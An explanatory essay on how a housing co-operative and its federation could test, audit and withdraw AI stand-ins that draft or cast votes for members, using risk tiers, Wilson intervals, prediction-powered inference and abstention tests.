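Once the member in flat 14 has authorised a stand-in, the board still has to decide what the stand-in may do for her. It makes more sense to demand more evidence for roles where an error would do more harm than to use the same test for every role. A test strict enough for binding votes would rule out harmless uses, and a looser one would let bad votes through.

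### Four roles, ordered by the cost of an error

The cost depends on how often the stand-in is wrong, how often somebody corrects it in time, and how much damage an uncorrected error does:

expected harm = P(error) × P(no correction) × harm

On this basis, four common roles run from the least risky to the most:

1. Rehearsing a procedure. The board tries out a ballot on simulated members. An error may lead it to choose a worse ballot, but nobody loses a vote.
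2. Drafting for approval. The stand-in writes an opinion or fills in a ballot, and the member sends it only if she agrees with it.
3. Casting a provisional vote. The vote counts unless she changes it before a deadline.
4. Giving binding assent. The stand-in accepts a rent rise or a compromise in her absence, and she can't undo it.

Provisional votes are much riskier than drafts, even though a member has the last word on both. If her stand-in is wrong one time in four and she catches nine out of ten errors in drafts, only 2.5% of what she sends will be wrong. But she has to choose to check a provisional vote, and if she does so as rarely as the Habermolt users whom Low and colleagues studied, about 23% of her votes will be wrong. A board should therefore treat provisional votes as almost binding until it has measured how often its own members check them.

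The order also holds only when the subject stays the same. A misleading rehearsal of a vote on whether to sell the building matters more than a binding vote on laundry hours.

### Published standards

Most published standards concern simulation, the least risky of these roles. In 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which runs large public dialogues about the future of AI, introduced a test for digital twins. In the test, described in CIP's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, a model is given a group's demographic profile and answers to earlier questions. The answers might show that 70% of young urban American women find emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable, and that 40% are neutral about bonds with fictional characters. The model then predicts how the group's answers about bonds with chatbots will split, and testers compare the prediction with the real answers.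 CIP wants predictions that are accurate, adapt to new information about a group, and are equally good for all populations.

CIP says an agent must have a faithful model of a person's interests before it is given authority to negotiate for them. CIP's own test can't show that a model meets this condition, because the test scores predictions about groups. It is suitable for rehearsals, but a stand-in that votes needs to be tested against the particular person it represents.

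In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) worry that simulations could be misused or wrong. A model of how immigrants respond to different policies could improve public services or help a hostile government plan deportations. Errors are hard to detect because nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy the government didn't choose. The paper proposes three preconditions: policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral findings, simulate people without their participation, or simulate without accountability.

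Participation here means that the people concerned help to choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure, compare the model with their own experience, and can contest the interpretation before it informs a decision. Accountability requires that a named party answer for each choice, that whoever commissions the simulation not control its validation, and that the people affected have a formal way to challenge it. Luo and colleagues also want developers to report who built a simulation, how they validated it and how it has performed in use, and to keep these reports up to date.

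These are proposals in a workshop paper, and nobody has yet shown how well they work. One of them counts any difference between the model's output and a community's reports as a failure of the model. That seems too strict for simulations of behaviour, because people can be wrong about how their neighbours behave. It fits a stand-in better, since the stand-in is supposed to reproduce the person's own view. If a simulation that only informs policy needs independent validation and a route of appeal, a stand-in that votes should need at least as much.

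Jarrett and colleagues trained their digital representatives for simulation, not for real meetings. They add that if somebody uses the simulations to improve another task, people have to evaluate that task. The training rewarded imitation rather than factual accuracy or transparency, so the models also copy the biases of the people they represent. Even if a new ballot works in simulation, the co-operative still has to try it on real members.

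Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, reach a similar conclusion about research. Scientists can simulate first and then test the most promising ideas on people, or they can validate a model in one setting and let it replace people in another. With the second approach, past agreement, however close, can't rule out systematic errors in the new setting. They cite a test on 156 published experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human studies had found none. A rehearsal could therefore easily show members responding better to a ballot with three options when the design makes no difference to them.

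### Evidence for each role

In the table, italics mark requirements that come from these published works. The others are inferences from the harm an error would cause, and a co-operative could reasonably set some of them differently. Each role must also meet any applicable requirements from the rows above it.

| Role | The person | The topic | The group outcome | Means of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
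| Rehearsal | *Members help to choose what the board simulates* | *Predictions are about equally good for all groups of members* | *Real members test any finding before the board relies on it* | *Someone independent validates the model, named people answer for each choice, and members can contest the results* |
| Draft for approval | She confirms both the position and the reasons | The record covers the topic, or the stand-in interviews her first | Drafts vary about as much as members' own opinions | She sends nothing that she hasn't approved |
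| Provisional vote | A held-out test that includes questions on which her views are unusual | The test uses the same kind of motion and ballot | An audit of randomly chosen members finds no error large enough to change the result | She gets notice and enough time, and the board measures how often members check |
| Binding assent | She has authorised votes on this topic, and the stand-in has passed a longer test | The stand-in abstains outside limits that she has set | The audit ends before the decision takes effect | The board logs every vote and can reopen a decision |

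Her approval of a draft is poor evidence that the draft is accurate, unless the board sometimes asks her for a plain yes or no before showing it to her.

If a stand-in can commit the person it represents to a compromise, testing it against her past answers is not enough, because the compromise may contain terms that nobody had thought of when she was interviewed. It is easier to test whether the stand-in keeps to limits she has set than whether it judges new terms as she would. If she authorises it to accept any rise up to 5%, or up to 8% with a hardship fund, the board can invent a hundred compromises and check whether it ever accepts one outside those limits.

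None of these works sets a minimum accuracy for a stand-in. At the least, it should serve her side better than her absence would. In a yes-or-no vote, a missing ballot reduces her side's margin by one vote, while a wrong one reduces it by two because it also adds a vote to the other side. Compared with her absence, a stand-in with accuracy *a* therefore adds an average of *a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1 votes to the margin, which is positive only when *a* is above one half. A fairer minimum is the accuracy of the neighbour who would otherwise hold her proxy. Both standards are low, and neither accounts for errors that many stand-ins share, so the board also has to check the group's result.

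### Twenty-seven right out of thirty

If the stand-in for flat 14 answers 27 of 30 held-out questions about the building correctly, it scores 90%. But 30 questions are a small sample of everything the co-operative might ask her, so the stand-in's long-run accuracy could differ much from that score. The textbook formula for a 95% interval (a range calculated so that, over repeated tests, 95% of such ranges contain the true value) gives 79% to 101%, but accuracy can't exceed 100%. If the stand-in had answered all 30 correctly, the formula would give a range of 100% to 100%, even though 30 correct answers don't prove that it is always right.

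*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends other methods for small tests, including the Wilson score interval:

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

With *p* = 0.9, *n* = 30 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 74% to 97%, so the stand-in might be wrong on anywhere from one question in thirty to one in four. With 270 right out of 300, the interval would shrink to between 86% and 93%, but few members would answer 300 questions about a roof.

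The uncertainty is much greater for the questions on which she differs from her neighbours. If there are six of these and all three errors fall among them, the interval for the stand-in's accuracy on them is 19% to 81%. The board then can't tell whether the stand-in is better than an empty chair on the questions where she most needs a vote of her own.

The interval is also valid only if the 30 questions are a random and fairly independent sample of the votes to come. Ten versions of one question about the lift provide much less evidence than ten separate questions. The questions must also be kept out of the stand-in's development. If the developer rewrites the stand-in's instructions after seeing which questions it missed, its next score on the same questions will overstate its accuracy.

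### Auditing a federation of 20,000

The co-operative belongs to a federation with 20,000 members, all of whom have stand-ins. On a motion to pool repair funds, the stand-ins' answers are 54% in favour. That majority is well outside the 0.7-point margin of error for a poll of 20,000 real people, but the margin accounts only for chance in who is sampled, and the stand-ins could also be wrong about their members' views.

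To find out, the federation picks 200 members at random and asks them directly, before they see how their stand-ins voted. Of these members, 47% support the motion, but their stand-ins' votes had shown 55% support. The stand-ins wrongly recorded 14% of the sample as supporting the motion and 6% as opposing it, which accounts for the difference (47 + 14 − 6 = 55).

The audit alone would give an estimate of 47%, but it leaves out what the other stand-ins reported. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use both. The method takes the average prediction for everyone and subtracts the average error found in the sample:

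corrected share = *F* − (*f* − *y*) = 54% − (55% − 47%) = 46%

*F* is the share of yes votes among all the stand-ins, *f* is the share among those in the audit, and *y* is the share among the audited members themselves. Survey statisticians have long known this as the difference estimator. The margin of error comes from two sources, the audit's limited size and the chance variation in the large set of predictions:

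margin = 1.96 × √( σ²<sub>error</sub>/*n* + σ²<sub>prediction</sub>/*N* )

Each audited stand-in has an error of +1 if it wrongly recorded a yes, −1 if it wrongly recorded a no, and 0 if it was right. The variance of these errors is 0.14 + 0.06 − 0.08² = 0.1936. The variance of the predictions is 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.2484. With *n* = 200 and *N* = 20,000, the margin is 6.1 points, and nearly all of it comes from the audit.

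| Evidence | Support for the motion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-ins, uncorrected | 54% | 53% to 55% |
| Audit alone | 47% | 40% to 54% |
| Stand-ins corrected by the audit | 46% | 40% to 52% |

The reported 54% lies outside the corrected interval, so the federation shouldn't announce a majority. It can't announce a defeat either, because the interval includes 50%. If the members were evenly split, a corrected estimate of 46% or lower would occur about one time in ten. To rule out a majority, the federation would have to audit about 480 members, assuming the estimate stayed at 46%. Holding a vote would be better, because about 4,000 stand-ins probably predict their members' votes incorrectly and the audit identifies only 40 of them.

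The stand-ins added little precision. The corrected estimate is about as precise as an audit of 254 members with no stand-ins, so the other 19,800 predictions helped only as much as 54 extra interviews would have. These imaginary stand-ins are also good ones, with votes that have a correlation of 0.61 with the members' own. The highest personal signal that Wang and colleagues found in the Twin-2K-500 experiments was 0.26. At a correlation of 0.26, even the best use of the predictions would only reduce the audit's margin of error from 6.9 points to about 6.7.

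Poor predictions can even make the estimate worse. If the stand-ins had wrongly recorded 20% as yes and 12% as no, the correction would still be 8 points but the margin would grow to 7.8, wider than with the audit alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with a weight λ that reduces the influence of weak predictions:

corrected share = *y* + λ(*F* − *f*)

Setting λ = 1 gives the formula above, and setting λ = 0 uses the audit alone. For the poorer stand-ins, the best weight λ gives a margin of about 6.4 points. For the better ones, the best λ is about 0.6, and the margin falls to 5.5 points.

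The method makes no assumptions about how the model works, which is useful when a company won't disclose how it works. It does assume that the audited members are a random sample of the federation and that nobody used their answers to build or adjust the stand-ins. Refusals are the most likely problem. If the federation contacts 500 people and 200 reply, those 200 probably care more about repairs than the other 300, and the formula won't correct for that. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some kinds of mismatch between the sample and the population, but only under further assumptions.

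*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies the same correction to simulated survey answers. Wang and colleagues draw on that work to suggest that scarce human answers may sometimes be more useful for correction than for training. A federation that can afford only 200 interviews should probably use them for the audit.

### Testing abstention

A stand-in that abstains when it should can be safe even with a mediocre record, but *Twin Worlds* (2026) notes that even large models often fail to do this.

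Researchers call the general approach selective prediction. The system gives each answer a confidence score and abstains when the score is below a threshold. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) describes the trade-off between coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and risk, which here is the share of those answers that are wrong. With 400 held-out answers pooled from many members, a test might produce figures like these:

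| Minimum confidence | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 100 | 100% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 280 | 42 | 70% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 160 | 8 | 40% | 5% |

If risk hardly falls as coverage shrinks, the confidence scores are useless, and raising the threshold just leaves people out at random. In this example risk does fall, so the scores are useful. A board that wants no more than 5% of votes to be wrong might choose a threshold of 0.9, where 8 of 160 answers (5%) were wrong, but with a sample this small the true error rate could be nearly 10%. *SCOPE* (2026) presents a method for AI judges that predict which of two texts people will prefer. It calibrates the threshold so that the expected share of errors among accepted judgements stays below a chosen limit. A co-operative could use the same approach, provided that its test questions resemble its motions.

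To test whether a vote is based on the member's own record, the board can delete the relevant evidence and ask the stand-in again. Good confidence scores don't prove that it is. For example, the record for the member in flat 14 includes her remark that no one should have to leave the building for lack of money. Her stand-in should vote for a hardship fund when the record includes that remark, and abstain when the remark is deleted and nothing else in the record is relevant. If it still votes yes with the same confidence after the deletion, it is probably giving the model's default answer.

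Abstentions also need checking for fairness, because they can reverse a result even when every vote cast is correct. In the co-operative's vote on the 8% rise, 56 members are in favour and 45 against. If their stand-ins never err but abstain for half of the yes voters and a fifth of the no voters, the motion loses 36 to 28. Abstentions could easily be this uneven if the yes voters tend to have shorter interviews or less common reasons. The board should compare coverage between groups of members as carefully as it compares accuracy.

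### Why evidence may not carry over

Each kind of motion needs its own audit, at least until several audits have found similar errors. The federation's stand-ins overstated support for pooling funds by 8 points, but they may understate support for allowing pets. If they put support for pets at 52% and the true figure is 55%, subtracting the 8 points would give an estimate of 44% and reverse the result.

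A new model version raises the same problem. In Wang and colleagues' test of how American partisans see each other, GPT-4.1-mini's estimates of four gaps between the parties were off by 44.8 points on average, and GPT-5.4's by 23.3. If both models erred in the same direction, a correction fitted to the older one would have overshot by about 20 points on the newer one. An upgrade to a more accurate model can therefore make a well-tested system less accurate.

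A correction that works for one group may not work for another. Wang and colleagues applied corrections learned from one sample to predictions for a second, but they couldn't tell how accurate the results were because nobody had asked the second group those questions. A federation that admits a new co-operative likewise can't tell how accurate its corrected predictions are for the new members until it has asked some of them.

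The board can prepare for new versions of the model by setting aside some of each member's answers and never adding them to her record. When the supplier releases a new version, the board can test the stand-in on those questions again at little cost. Each member should also answer a few new questions from time to time, because her old answers show only what she used to think.

### When to withdraw a stand-in

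Withdrawal needn't be all or nothing. A stand-in that loses the right to vote can often still write drafts, where its member will see the errors. The published standards above set no rules for withdrawal, so these are inferences:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The member cancels her permission, or it expires | Her stand-in stops at once |
| Her circumstances change, or she overturns several of its votes | It only drafts until she has updated the record and it has passed a new test |
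| The supplier changes the model, or anyone changes the shared instructions | All stand-ins only draft until they have passed again |
| An audit shows that errors favour one side | No stand-in votes on that kind of motion |
| The lead is smaller than the audit's margin of error | The members vote on that motion themselves |
| Somebody finds altered records or hidden instructions | The affected stand-ins stop, and an independent person examines the logs |

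The board should set these rules before it knows how any stand-in has voted. Otherwise, each side will find reasons to keep or suspend the stand-ins depending on whether it is winning.

The federation's audit would trigger two of these rules. The stand-ins overstated support by 8 points, with an interval of about 2 to 14, so chance is unlikely to explain the lean towards yes. The support they reported was also only 4 points above the 50% line, less than the audit's margin of 6.

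Rules for a single stand-in need to tolerate more errors. A stand-in that is right 90% of the time has about a 7% chance of getting three or more of its next ten votes wrong. If the federation suspended every stand-in with three or more errors in ten checked votes, it would suspend about 1,400 of its 20,000, even if all of them were performing as well as they did in their tests. Retesting a stand-in is better than removing it permanently, and the member can vote for herself in the meantime.

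The board must also decide what to do about votes that a faulty stand-in has already cast. If a proposal passed 56 to 45, six yes votes that should have been no would have changed the outcome. If the board later suspends stand-ins that cast six or more of the yes votes, it should ask the members they represented how they would have voted, and reopen the decision if the answers reverse the result.
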